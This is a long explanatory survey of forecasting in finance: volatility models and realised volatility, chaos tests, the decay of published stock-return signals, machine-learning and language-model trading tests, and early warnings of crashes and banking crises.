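In share markets, a fall usually raises volatility more than a rise of the same size, a difference that GARCH(1,1) cannot represent. Engle and Patton describe two explanations. The first is debt. If a business is worth 100 and owes 40, its shares are worth 60, and a 1 percent change in the value of the business moves them by 1.67 percent. If the business loses a tenth of its value, the shares are worth 50, and a 1 percent change now moves them by 1.8 percent. This increase is small compared with the jump in the example above. In the second explanation, the expected rise in volatility causes the fall, because investors who learn that volatility is about to rise want fewer shares.

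Either way, modellers can allow for it by giving falls a larger weight. If the weight α is 0.15 after a fall and 0.03 after a rise, a 5 percent fall lifts the example's forecast to 2.2 percent, but a 5 percent rise lifts it only to 1.3 percent. Researchers have generally not found this asymmetry in exchange rates, where a fall in one currency is a rise in the other.

Some volatility can be forecast from a calendar. Andersen and Bollerslev found that the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar moved much more than usual around the release of US employment and price figures. Traders knew the release times weeks ahead, but they could not know whether the figures would be better or worse than expected.

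### Why good forecasts scored badly

By the 1990s many economists doubted that GARCH forecasts were useful in practice. The models fitted past data well, but when researchers compared each forecast with the squared return that followed, the R² was usually a few percent. *Answering the Skeptics* (Andersen and Bollerslev, 1998) showed that squared returns are such a noisy measure of volatility that even accurate forecasts would have a low R².

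Nobody can observe a day's volatility directly. A return is the day's volatility multiplied by a random factor, so the price might move by 0.1 percent on one day and 2 percent on another even if volatility was exactly 1 percent on both. The squared returns would be 0.01 and 4, and a correct forecast of 1 for both days would look badly wrong. Andersen and Bollerslev calculated that even if GARCH(1,1) were exactly true and the random factor followed a bell curve, the model's R² against squared returns could not exceed a third. With the weights they estimated for two exchange rates, the R² would be only 6 and 10 percent.

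They therefore measured volatility by splitting each day into 288 five-minute intervals, squaring the return in each and adding up the squares. The total is the day's realised variance, and its square root is the realised volatility. If volatility is constant through the day and returns follow a bell curve, the typical error of a sum of n squares is √(2/n) times the true variance. This error falls from 141 percent with one daily return to 8 percent with 288 five-minute returns.

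Andersen and Bollerslev fitted GARCH(1,1) to daily returns from October 1987 to September 1992 and forecast each of the next 260 weekdays. The forecasts are the same in every row of this table, and only the yardstick changes:

| Returns used to measure volatility | Typical measuring error | R², mark–dollar | R², yen–dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 141% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Every 8 hours | 82% | 13.3% | 9.5% |
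| Every hour | 29% | 33.1% | 23.7% |
| Every 5 minutes | 8% | 47.9% | 39.2% |

The mark's score is almost exactly what a computer simulation of the model predicted. The yen's score is lower, partly because of a few sudden jumps, and rises to 45.6 percent when the two most volatile days are left out. In the simulation, even perfect measurement of volatility gave an R² of only about 50 percent, because volatility also changes during the day in ways that cannot be predicted from the previous day's data. The test covers one-day-ahead forecasts for two currencies over one year.

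More frequent prices don't make estimates of the average return more accurate. Five-minute returns add up to the change between the first price and the last, so an average calculated from them is no more accurate than one calculated from those two prices. Measuring the average return therefore takes decades of data, while a single day of frequent prices is enough to measure that day's volatility.

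Sampling prices too often also causes error. Dealers buy at a slightly lower price than they sell, and recorded trades jump between the two. Suppose the gap is 0.1 percent, the true value does not move all day, and each five-minute price is equally likely to be the higher or the lower one. Half of the 288 intervals in 24 hours then show a change of 0.1 percent. The squared changes add up to 1.44, and the measured volatility is the square root of that, 1.2 percent, when it should be zero. Andersen and Bollerslev used the midpoint between the two prices, which removes most of this error.

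### Forecasting from realised volatility

Once volatility could be measured, analysts could forecast it with an ordinary regression. Hsieh's *Chaos and Nonlinear Dynamics* (1991) was an early example. Andersen and Bollerslev cite it, and a related paper by Hsieh and William Fung, for R² values of 34 to 55 percent in shares, bonds and currencies, using volatility measured from 15-minute returns.

The standard version today comes from the Italian economist Fulvio Corsi, who in 2009 predicted tomorrow's realised volatility from three averages: the past day, the past week and the past month. With invented but plausible weights, the rule might be

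tomorrow = 0.1 + 0.4 × day + 0.3 × week + 0.2 × month

If daily volatility is 1 percent for a month and then 3 percent for one day, the daily, weekly and monthly averages are 3, 1.4 and 1.09 percent, and the forecast is 1.9 percent. The forecast falls back quickly if the next day is calm, but if the turbulence lasts a week, the weekly average keeps the forecast high.

Machine learning has had trouble improving on this rule. Kim Christensen, Mathias Siggaard and Bezirgen Veliyev reported in 2023 that neural networks and other methods beat models of Corsi's type on the companies in the Dow Jones index, with larger gains at longer lead times. In 2024 Francesco Audrino and Jonathan Chassot tested more than 1,400 shares and chose more carefully how much past data to fit the baseline on and how often to refit it. The machine-learning models then failed to beat the baseline when all the models worked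 from the same information. In 2025 Anubha Goel and colleagues tried TimesFM, a Google model trained in advance on many kinds of time series. It gave reasonable volatility forecasts without adjustment, but it outperformed the traditional models only after the researchers had repeatedly retrained it on new market data.

These results are compatible if most of the predictable part of volatility is a slow decay that three averages already capture. A flexible model can then improve forecasts only slightly, so which model does better in a comparison depends on details such as how the competing model was fitted.

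### The forecast inside option prices

Option traders forecast volatility too, and their prices reveal the forecast. An option is the right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The holder gains from large moves in one direction and can ignore moves in the other, so an option is worth more when volatility is higher. For an option to buy a share at its present price, a good approximation is

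option price = 0.4 × share price × volatility over the option's life

If the share trades at 100 and a one-month option costs 2.3, the volatility is 2.3/40, or 5.75 percent a month. Multiplying by √12 gives about 20 percent a year, which is the implied volatility. The VIX index comes from a more elaborate calculation of this kind, using options on large US companies.

Implied volatility should reflect news that past prices cannot contain, such as an election next week, but the early evidence was mixed. In 1993 Linda Canina and Stephen Figlewski found that the implied volatility of options on US shares was almost no help in predicting later volatility. In 1998 Bent Jesper Christensen and Nagpurnanand Prabhala used a longer record, with months that did not overlap, and corrected for errors in the implied figures. They found that implied volatility predicted later volatility better than past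 volatility did.

Option prices also show that traders expect volatility to return to normal. In the example, where the market has just fallen 5 percent, the formula gives an average volatility of 27 percent a year over the next month and 21 percent over the next year, against a long-run level of 16. One-month options should therefore become much more expensive, and one-year options somewhat more expensive. Engle and Patton note that implied volatilities do vary less for options with longer lives.

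Implied volatility is a biased forecast, however. On average it exceeds the volatility that follows, because buyers pay extra for protection against large falls.

### Why traders leave the pattern in place

Traders who know that a share's price will move a lot on Friday, but not in which direction, have no reason to buy or sell the share, so competition does not remove the large move the way it would remove a predictable rise.

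Traders can bet on the size of a price move by buying or selling options. Once everyone expects a turbulent month, options already cost more, so a buyer profits only if the month is even more turbulent than expected. Competition among traders therefore removes the profit from forecasting volatility, but volatility remains predictable.

Option sellers profit on average from the excess of implied over actual volatility, but they can lose heavily in a single month. Suppose a share trades at 100, and a trader sells two one-month options on it, one to buy at 100 and one to sell at 100. If implied volatility is 20 percent and actual volatility will be 16, the trader receives about 4.6 and pays out 3.7 on average, a profit of 0.9 a month. If the share falls 20 percent in one month, the trader pays out 20 and loses 15.4, the average profit of about 17 months. The excess is at least partly a premium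 for insuring buyers against such moves. XIV, an investment product that gained when expected volatility fell, lost more than 90 percent of its value on 5 February 2018.

Acting on a volatility forecast may strengthen the pattern. Some funds try to keep their risk constant by holding fewer shares when volatility rises. When the forecast rises from 1 to 1.8 percent, such a fund should sell about 44 percent of its shares. If many funds do so at once, their selling moves the price further and prolongs the turbulence.

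### Could prices be chaotic?

Clusters of large price moves at irregular intervals look a little like the irregular switches between wings in Lorenz's system. Scheinkman and LeBaron's *Nonlinear Dynamics and Stock Returns* (1989) starts from the fact that simple rules without any chance can produce output that looks random. Interest in chaos in markets grew after US shares fell by about a fifth on 19 October 1987. Hsieh writes that a popular explanation for why such large moves were so frequent was that the market is chaotic.

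If a few equations drove prices, analysts could in principle find them and forecast the next few moves. Analysts looked for signs of this by measuring the number of dimensions in which returns vary. They treated each run of m successive returns as a point in m-dimensional space and calculated the share of pairs of points within a distance ε of each other. If the returns are random, halving ε cuts that share about 4-fold for runs of two and 64-fold for runs of six. If the returns come from a system like Lorenz's, whose dimension is about 2, the share falls about 4-fold however long the runs are.

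The method needs a lot of data. David Ruelle argued in 1990 that N observations cannot reveal a dimension above about 2 log₁₀ N. With 1,000 weekly returns, or about 19 years of data, the limit is about 6, so an estimate near 6 may reflect too little data rather than chaos. A careful researcher also runs the calculation on simulated random series of the same length to see what chance produces. *Chaos and Nonlinear Forecastability in Economics and Finance* (LeBaron, 1994) reviewed the search for chaos and found one strong claim of low-dimensional chaos in share prices, with a dimension below 3. The claim rested on monthly data and lacked convincing simulations, and LeBaron advised scepticism.

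### A test for any pattern at all

A simpler question is whether returns are independent of one another. Broock, Scheinkman and colleagues (1996), in *A test for independence based on the correlation dimension*, present a test that economists call BDS, after its inventors' initials. Pick two days at random, and let p be the chance that their returns differ by less than ε. Then pick two random runs of m days and ask how often all m matching pairs of returns are that close. If returns are independent and their distribution never changes, the answer is

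pᵐ

The invented market with calm and turbulent spells fails this test, although the direction of its moves is pure chance. For ε = 0.5 percent, p is 30 percent, so two-day runs would match 9 percent of the time if days were independent. They actually match 10.7 percent of the time, because calm days usually come next to other calm days and resemble each other closely. With enough data, the BDS test detects this difference, but it cannot show what causes it. LeBaron states that BDS is not a test for chaos.

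Researchers can narrow down the cause by fitting a model and testing what remains. To remove changing volatility, they divide each return by the volatility forecast for that day. In the invented market, dividing by the correct volatility leaves independent draws from a bell curve, so the pattern disappears. Real returns behave similarly. Scheinkman and LeBaron had found dependence in weekly returns on US shares, and Hsieh concluded in 1991 that changing volatility explained most of such structure. By 2001 researchers had largely agreed that the search for low-dimensional chaos had failed, as Chen (2001) reports, and that GARCH models captured much, but not all, of the structure.

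### What the tests leave open

LeBaron gives an economic reason to doubt that anyone will find simple chaos in prices. Estimating a Lyapunov exponent from data means measuring how quickly good forecasts deteriorate, so the forecasts must be good to begin with. He calculated what a trader would have earned from 1974 to 1992 by knowing in advance only whether the pound would rise or fall against the dollar each week. The return was about 1 percent a week, or 68 percent a year. Even after paying an unrealistically high cost of 0.5 percent on a trade every week, the trader would have made about 30 percent a year. A reliably measured exponent would probably imply even better forecasts. Competing traders would be unlikely to leave such an opportunity unused for 18 years.

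This argument applies much less to volatility or trading volume than to prices, because a pattern in them need not offer a profit. LeBaron examined volatility and volume together, using daily data from the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 1988. Overall, disturbances died away. But when he split the days into four groups by volume and volatility, disturbances could grow on days with low volume, while they shrank on days with high volume. For days when both volume and volatility were low, he reports a figure of 3.85, which by his definition is the square of the growth factor, so a small disturbance could at most nearly double by the next day. He did not call this chaos, because outside shocks keep pushing the market from one state to another, but it resembles the uneven predictability that Smith mapped on Lorenz's attractor.

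He also found that the direction of price moves is slightly predictable, and that one period's return predicts the next better when markets have been calm. Using this effect slightly improved out-of-sample forecasts, mostly for weekly exchange rates.

The tests make it very unlikely that a few equations without noise generate share prices or exchange rates. They cannot exclude chaos with many dimensions, or a chaotic system that outside news constantly disturbs. Close matches to past states are as scarce in a system with many dimensions as they are for the global atmosphere, and the market's rules and traders would change long before anyone had enough data. No test on existing records could tell such a market from one driven by chance.

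## Published trading signals: patterns that weaken once known

Competition should wear away any pattern that traders can use to choose shares. Finance researchers have published hundreds of these patterns, called signals, and can use the publication dates to measure how fast they wear away. An investor with a good signal can predict which shares will beat others without predicting whether the whole market will rise.

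### Momentum, step by step

The best-known signal is momentum, the tendency of shares that have done well over the past few months to keep beating other shares for several months more. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, tested it on US shares from 1965 to 1989. Their main version works like this:

1. Sort all shares by their return over the past six months.
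2. Buy equal amounts of the top tenth, the winners.
3. Sell the bottom tenth, the losers, short. This means borrowing the shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them.
4. Hold both groups for six months and subtract the losers' return from the winners'.

The short sales pay for the purchases, and the market's swings largely cancel out. If the winners lose 4 percent in a falling market and the losers lose 5 percent, the investor gains 1 percent.

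On average the winners returned 1.74 percent a month and the losers 0.79 percent, a gap of 0.95 points. Exposure to the market does not explain the gap, because the winners typically moved by 1.28 percent and the losers by 1.36 percent when the market moved by 1 percent. After adjusting for this small difference, Jegadeesh and Titman put the gap at 1 percent a month, which compounds to 12.7 percent a year. An investor has to replace about 85 percent of the winners and 85 percent of the losers every six months, and each replacement takes a sale and a purchase. At 0.5 percent per trade this costs 3.4 percent a year, which leaves 9.3 percent.

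The strategy made money in two months out of three but lost about 7 percent in an average January. Its portfolios gained 9.5 percent on average in the year after they were formed, then lost more than half of that gain over the next two years. Investors may react too slowly to news about a company at first and later push its price too far.

Momentum strategies also crash at times. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (Döbelt, 2026) cites a finding by Kent Daniel and Tobias Moskowitz that 14 of the 15 worst months for momentum came after the market had fallen over the previous two years. When the market rebounds, the stocks that had fallen most tend to rise most, and momentum investors have sold those stocks short. Part of momentum's average return may therefore be a reward for this risk.

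### Ninety-seven signals before and after publication

A published signal may have worked by luck, because it rewards a risk, or because investors misprice some shares. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, found a way to tell these apart. They rebuilt 97 signals from 80 studies in peer-reviewed journals. For each signal they bought the fifth of shares it favoured most, sold short the fifth it favoured least, and tracked the monthly return through three periods:

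| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| Sample used in the original study | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% |

Because the signals cover different years, McLean and Pontiff compared each signal's later returns with its own earlier returns. On average, returns were 26 percent lower after the original study's sample ended and 58 percent lower after publication.

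A signal that worked only by luck should fail as soon as new data arrive, whether or not anybody has read about it. Luck can therefore explain at most the 26 percent of a typical signal's return in its original sample that was lost before publication. If a signal's return is a reward for taking a risk, publication should make no difference, because investors who dislike the risk will still avoid it. The further 32 points lost after publication are evidence that investors had mispriced the shares and that traders who read the research began to correct the prices. Traders removed at least these 32 points, and the other 42 percent of the original return remained.

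The 32 cents is a minimum because some traders learn of a signal before publication, from drafts or at conferences. Returns held up for the first 12 months after the sample ended and fell only later, which also suggests early trading, since returns due to luck should disappear at once. McLean and Pontiff warn, though, that estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

Trading also became cheaper over these decades, and hedge funds grew, so all signals might have weakened even without publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared published and unpublished signals in the same months, and still found a 53 percent fall in returns after publication. After a signal was published, short sellers also bet more heavily against the shares it predicted would do badly, and its returns moved more closely with those of other published signals. Both changes are consistent with the same funds trading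 on all of these signals.

Individual signals can differ from the average over all 97. Jegadeesh and Titman reported in 2001 that momentum had done better since their 1993 paper than before it.

### How many signals were luck?

The upper limit of 26 percent applies to the average signal in that collection. Researchers disagree about how many individual signals are real. The usual test divides a signal's average return by the typical error in that average, which gives the t-statistic. A worthless signal has a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty. A researcher who tries 1,000 worthless signals should therefore expect about 50 to pass, and journals publish the ones that pass. Jegadeesh and Titman describe an early case from 1967, when Robert Levy announced a profitable rule for buying recent winners after trying 68 rules. Two other researchers found that it did no better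 than holding the market over a period mostly outside his data.

Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu applied this reasoning to 316 published factors in 2016. They argued that a new signal should have a t-statistic above 3, which only about 3 in 1,000 worthless signals would reach. They also argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen came to the opposite conclusion. Jensen (2023), a thesis that includes their study, reports that most signals can be replicated, and most also work in later years and in countries the original researchers had not studied. The 153 signals fall into 13 themes, so evidence for one signal supports the others in its theme.

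Jensen and his co-authors allow for luck by starting from the belief that a signal probably earns nothing and letting the data pull the estimate upwards. McLean and Pontiff's figures can illustrate this. Their average signal earned 0.58 percent a month with a typical error of about 0.16. Suppose a researcher believes beforehand that true returns scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Weighting the belief and the measurement by one over their squared errors, as weather forecasters do when they blend an earlier forecast with a thermometer reading, gives

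0.58 × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0256) = 0.45

That is 22 percent below the measured return, close to the decline McLean and Pontiff found before publication. On this view, some decline is normal and does not mean the signal was false.

The two sides also mean different things by replication. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, note that one team found that most of 452 signals failed, while another reproduced almost all of 319, and attribute the gap partly to differences in definitions, samples and thresholds. Recalculating a signal from the same data can confirm the arithmetic, but a result that arose by chance will appear again. Tests on data from new years and new countries are much better evidence, and for the average signal they favour Jensen and his co-authors.

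There is more reason to suspect luck in recent signals. According to *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, the year of publication alone explains 30 percent of the differences in how much signals weaken, and each later year adds about 5 percentage points to the loss. Both trading and luck could account for this, because investors now put more money into new signals and researchers may have found the easy ones first. But the other characteristics that help predict decay, such as the number of operations needed to calculate a signal, suggest that researchers were fitting noise.

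### Why some profit remains

Competition should not remove all the profit because, as Grossman and Stiglitz argued, traders stop doing research once it no longer covers its cost.

Suppose, for example, that when n funds trade on the same research, each earns 100/(n + 1)² million dollars a year from it, because every fund's trades move prices against the others. If the research costs each fund 1 million dollars a year, the number of funds settles at nine, each earning exactly enough to cover that cost. A tenth fund would cut everyone's earnings to 0.83 million. The nine funds together still earn 9 million a year from mispriced shares before research costs, but no outsider can profit by joining them.

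If a journal publishes the research and the cost of using it falls to 0.25 million, the number of funds rises to 19 and their combined earnings fall to 4.75 million. Prices become more accurate but not perfect, much as McLean and Pontiff found. The signals they studied also kept more of their returns when they relied on shares that are expensive or risky to trade.

Trading costs consume much of the return that remains. Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, examined 204 signals. After allowing for trading costs, publication effects and changes in trading technology since the early 2000s, they expect the average signal to earn only about 0.04 percent a month, or half a percent a year. Large investors may do better. Zhu and Cai cite a study of one institution's actual trades that found lower costs for some strategies than several academic studies had estimated.

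### Forecasts that change the outcome

A storm follows the same path whether or not anybody has forecast it, so meteorologists can publish their best methods without making them less accurate. Forecasts do affect share prices, and people who commit fraud change their behaviour when they learn how investigators look for them. A public forecast about people's behaviour can therefore make itself less accurate, though this may not always happen.

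Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that it need not. Suppose that farmers plant more wheat when they expect a higher price, and a larger harvest then lowers the price. If they expect a price of F, the price at harvest will be

P = 180 − 0.8F

Without a published forecast, the farmers expect last year's price of 120, so they plant a lot and the price falls to 84. An economist who predicts this but doesn't publish it will be right. If the economist publishes the forecast of 84, farmers plant less and the price is 112.8. But if the economist publishes 100, the price will be 180 − 80 = 100, and the forecast will be correct.

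The number 100 is a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a fixed point exists if the outcome stays within limits and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The forecaster must also know how people will react, which is much harder than solving the equation.

A share-price forecast can also be a fixed point, meaning that it stays true after people react to it, but it is of little use to traders. If traders believe a forecast that a share will rise from 100 to 110 by Friday, they bid it up at once. The price may well still be 110 on Friday, but anyone who buys after the reaction earns nothing from the rise. A forecast that the share will still rise by 10 percent after everyone has had a chance to buy cannot come true in this way. Only a rise small enough to be a fair reward for risk, or too small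 to cover the cost of trading, can remain predictable after publication.

### Machine learning across thousands of shares

Analysts have many more examples to learn from when they compare shares than when they forecast the whole market. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, used nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. They combined 94 characteristics of each share with economic data to make more than 900 signals, and scored monthly forecasts out of sample:

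| Method | R², single shares | R², S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on three well-known signals | 0.16% | −0.22% |
| Decision trees and neural networks | 0.33–0.40% | 1.08–1.80% |

An ordinary regression on all 900 signals did much worse than forecasting no excess return, because it fitted noise. The trees and networks did better largely because they could combine signals, for example by weighting past returns differently for small companies. The forecasts for the index are averages of those for its member companies, so much of the noise in single shares cancels out.

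An R² of 0.4 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.063, enough to predict the direction correctly about 52 percent of the time. That is nearly worthless for one share, but on 1,000 independent bets an investor would have about a 90 percent chance of being right more often than wrong. Real shares move together, so the advantage is smaller than this, but it explains how Gu and colleagues obtained a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.35 from buying the shares with the best forecasts and selling those with the worst, compared with 0.51 from holding the index. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (Kim, Jeong and Jang, 2025) reports an R² of 10.5 percent for returns over a whole year, although yearly returns measured every month overlap and so contain fewer independent tests than they seem to.

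Avramov, Cheng and Metzker later found, in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, that profits from machine-learning trading strategies came largely from shares that are hard to trade. The strategies were much less profitable when very small or financially distressed companies were left out, and the cost of their frequent trading reduced profits further.

Some of the early success also came from hindsight. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, point out that earlier tests had the computer trade on signals that researchers discovered only years after the simulated trades. If a signal became famous in 2005 because it had worked since 1980, a test that trades on it in 1990 uses knowledge that came later. Wrong dates in the data can distort results even more. Zhu and Cai describe a machine-learning strategy whose abnormal return disappeared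 when other researchers matched each predictor to the day it became available.

Profits have also shrunk over time. Döbelt trained neural networks on the daily returns of companies in the S&P 500 and found that the networks' trading returns after 2008 never came close to those of the late 1990s, except partly in 2020. *Machine Learning and the Stock Market* reports the same decline for trading rules that computers derived from past prices. Traders may have exploited such patterns less in other markets. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?*, trained a network on price charts of Chinese shares, and trading on its forecasts for 2021 to 2025 remained profitable at costs of up to 0.1 percent per purchase or sale.

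### The M6 contest

A live contest removes hindsight because nobody knows the outcomes when teams submit their forecasts. Spyros Makridakis, who has organised forecasting contests since the 1980s, ran the M6 contest from early 2022 to early 2023 on 50 large US companies and 50 exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, each team gave the probability that each asset would finish in each fifth of the 100, ranked by return. The teams also chose a portfolio.

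The baseline forecast gave every asset a 20 percent chance of each rank. Only about 23 percent of the 163 teams beat it over the year, and the winner's error was about 2 percent lower than the baseline's. About 29 percent of teams beat the baseline portfolio, which held equal amounts of every asset. Teams with better forecasts did not reliably earn better returns.

A team could also beat the forecasting baseline without predicting which shares would rise. Volatile shares are more likely than less volatile funds to land in the top or bottom fifth, so a good volatility forecast improves a team's probabilities. It doesn't help the team decide what to buy, which may be one reason forecasts and returns were so loosely related.

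### Language models and the years they have read about

Language models offer a new way to forecast share prices because they can read news as well as prices. Zhu and Cai describe a study in which Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked a GPT model whether headlines were good or bad for a company. Its answers helped predict later price moves, especially for small companies and bad news. The signal weakened as more people began using such models, which fits McLean and Pontiff's results.

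Testing such a model on past years is difficult because its training text may describe what happened next. The training text of a model trained in 2025 includes reports that Nvidia's shares soared in 2023, so the model may "forecast" the rise from memory. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this effect with GPT-5.6 Luna, a mid-size OpenAI model. Wang asked it how individual shares had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking, and it got the direction right 75 percent of the time. For dates after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

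Hiding company names and dates reduces the problem, but Zhu and Cai cite evidence that models can still recognise the period. Testing only on months after a model's training data ends is safer, as is training a series of models on data that ends at different dates.

Many tests of news signals have a similar flaw. They match headlines to prices by calendar day, so a headline from 16:05 counts as known at the 16:00 close. Wang tested a simple rule of buying after good company news and selling short after bad. With headlines matched by day, the rule earned 0.32 percent per trade in 2026. When Wang instead used the time of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07 percent.

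Tests that avoid these traps have mostly found little skill. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested models only on data from the months after their training, and most struggled to beat buying shares and holding them. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models on live markets, and those that ranked highest on general ability were not the best traders.

Wang's own, larger test had six small and mid-size models trade shares in 56 big US companies once a week through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026, for 91 runs in all. No run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to broad investment styles would explain, and the average return was 2.3 percent a year below that level. The trades did about as well as trades in random shares from the same industries, and in separate runs two of the models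 earned as much without headlines as with them. In 2020 the models on average held 69 percent of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14 percent at its low. The models showed no trading skill even in 2020 and 2022, which every model could have remembered from its training period.

Larger models might do better, but testing one only on data from after its training would take years. Wang puts the typical error in a run's abnormal return at about 7.2 percentage points for a year of data. Confirming a real advantage of 5 points a year requires cutting that error to about 2.5 points, which takes (7.2/2.5)², or about eight, years of data. If the method became public in the meantime, other traders would have most of those years to copy it.

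## Crashes and financial crises: rising odds without a date

Forecasters can sometimes show that a crash has become much more likely than usual, but nobody can reliably predict when one will happen. A crash is a large fall in the price of shares or other assets. In a banking crisis, many banks fail or stop lending, which also hurts people who own no shares. Both happened in 2008, but in October 1987 US shares crashed without setting off a banking crisis.

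### Forty industries that doubled

Eugene Fama, a leading defender of the efficient-market hypothesis, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". A price that soars and then collapses meets this definition only if the collapse was predictable. To show that it was, a researcher has to apply the same rule to every soaring price, including those that never collapsed. Histories of bubbles usually leave those out.

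Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) studied 48 US industries from 1926 to 2014 in *Bubbles for Fama*. They found 40 run-ups in which an industry's shares returned at least 100 percent over two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the shares fell by 40 percent or more from any point in the next two years. By that measure 21 of the 40 crashed, compared with 14 percent of industries in a typical two-year period.

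Crashes were more common after larger run-ups, and they found the same pattern in industries outside the United States from 1987 to 2012:

| Size of the two-year run-up | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups elsewhere | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
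| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any industry at any time | | 14% | | 24% |

Volatility explains only part of why industries crash more often after a run-up. Soaring industries are volatile, and volatile shares make more large moves in both directions, but industries that had doubled crashed more often than other equally volatile industries. Large further gains did not become more likely as the run-ups grew. After a run-up of 100 percent, 18 percent of US industries earned another 40 percent above the safe interest rate, compared with 13 percent after a run-up of 150 percent.

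### Why the average return was not clearly low

Fama was mostly right about average returns, which his own test concerns. The 40 US industries returned an average of 7 percent in the year after the run-up. Over two years they returned nothing, the same as the market. But the 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42 percent over two years, while the other 19 gained 46 percent. An investor who sold every industry that doubled would have avoided the losses and missed gains of about the same size. Healthcare shares, for example, had doubled by April 1978 and returned another 70 percent over the next two years.

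Selling early was expensive even in the industries that crashed. On average, their prices kept rising for six months after they met the test and gained another 30 percent. Computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999, rose another 113 percent over 17 months and then fell 68 percent. Two years after meeting the test, they were 32 percent below their March 1999 price. An investor who sold $100 of them short that month would have been down $113 at the peak, and few investors could have held on long enough to profit. Fama makes a similar point about Robert Shiller, who drew attention to high US share prices in December 1996, after which prices doubled before they fell.

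However, these industries' average return kept up with the market's partly because the whole market did badly. Over two years they returned 10 percent less than the safe interest rate, whereas the average industry usually returns 21 percent more than that rate. With so few cases, the shortfall is too uncertain to show that investors should have expected a loss, which is what Fama's definition requires.

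Greenwood, Shleifer and You argue that investors could have done better by looking at more than the price. Run-ups that ended in crashes more often came with rising volatility, heavy issues of new shares, faster gains among younger companies and an especially abrupt price increase. An investor who used these signs to decide when to sell would have gained little, if anything, after one year but would have gained after two. They warn that some of the signs may have worked by luck, because they tried 11 characteristics on 40 cases, though several held up after a correction for this.

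### Credit booms and banking crises

A price boom is more dangerous when buyers borrow, because the losses can reach the lenders. Suppose a house worth 100 rises to 125, and a bank then lends a buyer 90 percent of the price, or 112.5. If the price returns to its original 100 and the buyer cannot repay, the bank loses 12.5. A bank with many such loans may fail.

In *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor tested whether lending predicts banking crises, using records from 14 countries between 1870 and 2008. Crises were modestly more likely after several years of fast growth in bank loans. When lending had grown one standard deviation faster than usual, the chance of a crisis rose by about 2.8 percentage points.

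Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, found a much stronger signal when fast lending and fast price growth came together. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and counted a crisis when bank shares fell by at least 30 percent amid widespread bank failures, or when a banking panic broke out. Crises began in about 4 percent of country-years. They say a country is in the "red zone" for business if two things are true of the past three years:

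- Business debt has risen by more than 9 percent of GDP, which puts it in the top fifth of all cases.
- Share prices have risen by more than about 30 percent after inflation, which puts them in the top third.

The household red zone works the same way, with household debt and house prices. The table gives the chance of a crisis starting within three years:

| Growth over the past three years | Business debt and share prices | Household debt and house prices |
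|---|---|---|
| Both in the middle of the range | 8% | 3% |
| Prices fast, debt in the middle | 11% | 1% |
| Debt fast, prices in the middle | 19% | 13% |
| Both fast | 45% | 37% |

Fast price growth alone barely raised the odds of a financial crisis. The proposed explanation is that debt and prices rise together when lenders become too optimistic and lend to borrowers who will struggle to repay. This view goes back to the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger. It contradicts Hank Paulson and Tim Geithner, two of the officials who managed the 2008 crisis, who have described such crises as unpredictable.

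The signal does not depend on hindsight about 2008. It was at least as strong in data from before 2000 alone. With each year's thresholds set only from earlier years, as a regulator would have had to set them, the red zone raised the chance of a crisis by 34 percentage points instead of 38 for business, and by 24 instead of 30 for households. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Germany, which had a crisis in 2008, was nowhere near either zone in 2007. But about a third of the countries studied were in one, and a version of the forecast that accounts for this gave Germany a 37 percent chance of a crisis within three years.

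### A regulator's hits and false alarms

A regulator who acts on the rule has to choose how sensitive to make it. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues also define a looser "yellow zone", in which debt growth is in the top two-fifths and price growth is in the top two-thirds.

| When the alarm sounds | Years with an alarm | Crisis followed within three years | Crises with an alarm in the three years before |
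|---|---|---|---|
| Business and households both in the red zone | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Either one in the red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Either one in the yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

The strictest alarm is usually followed by a crisis, but it misses most crises. The loosest alarm catches four crises in five, but it goes off so often that nearly three in five crisis-free years come within three years of an alarm.

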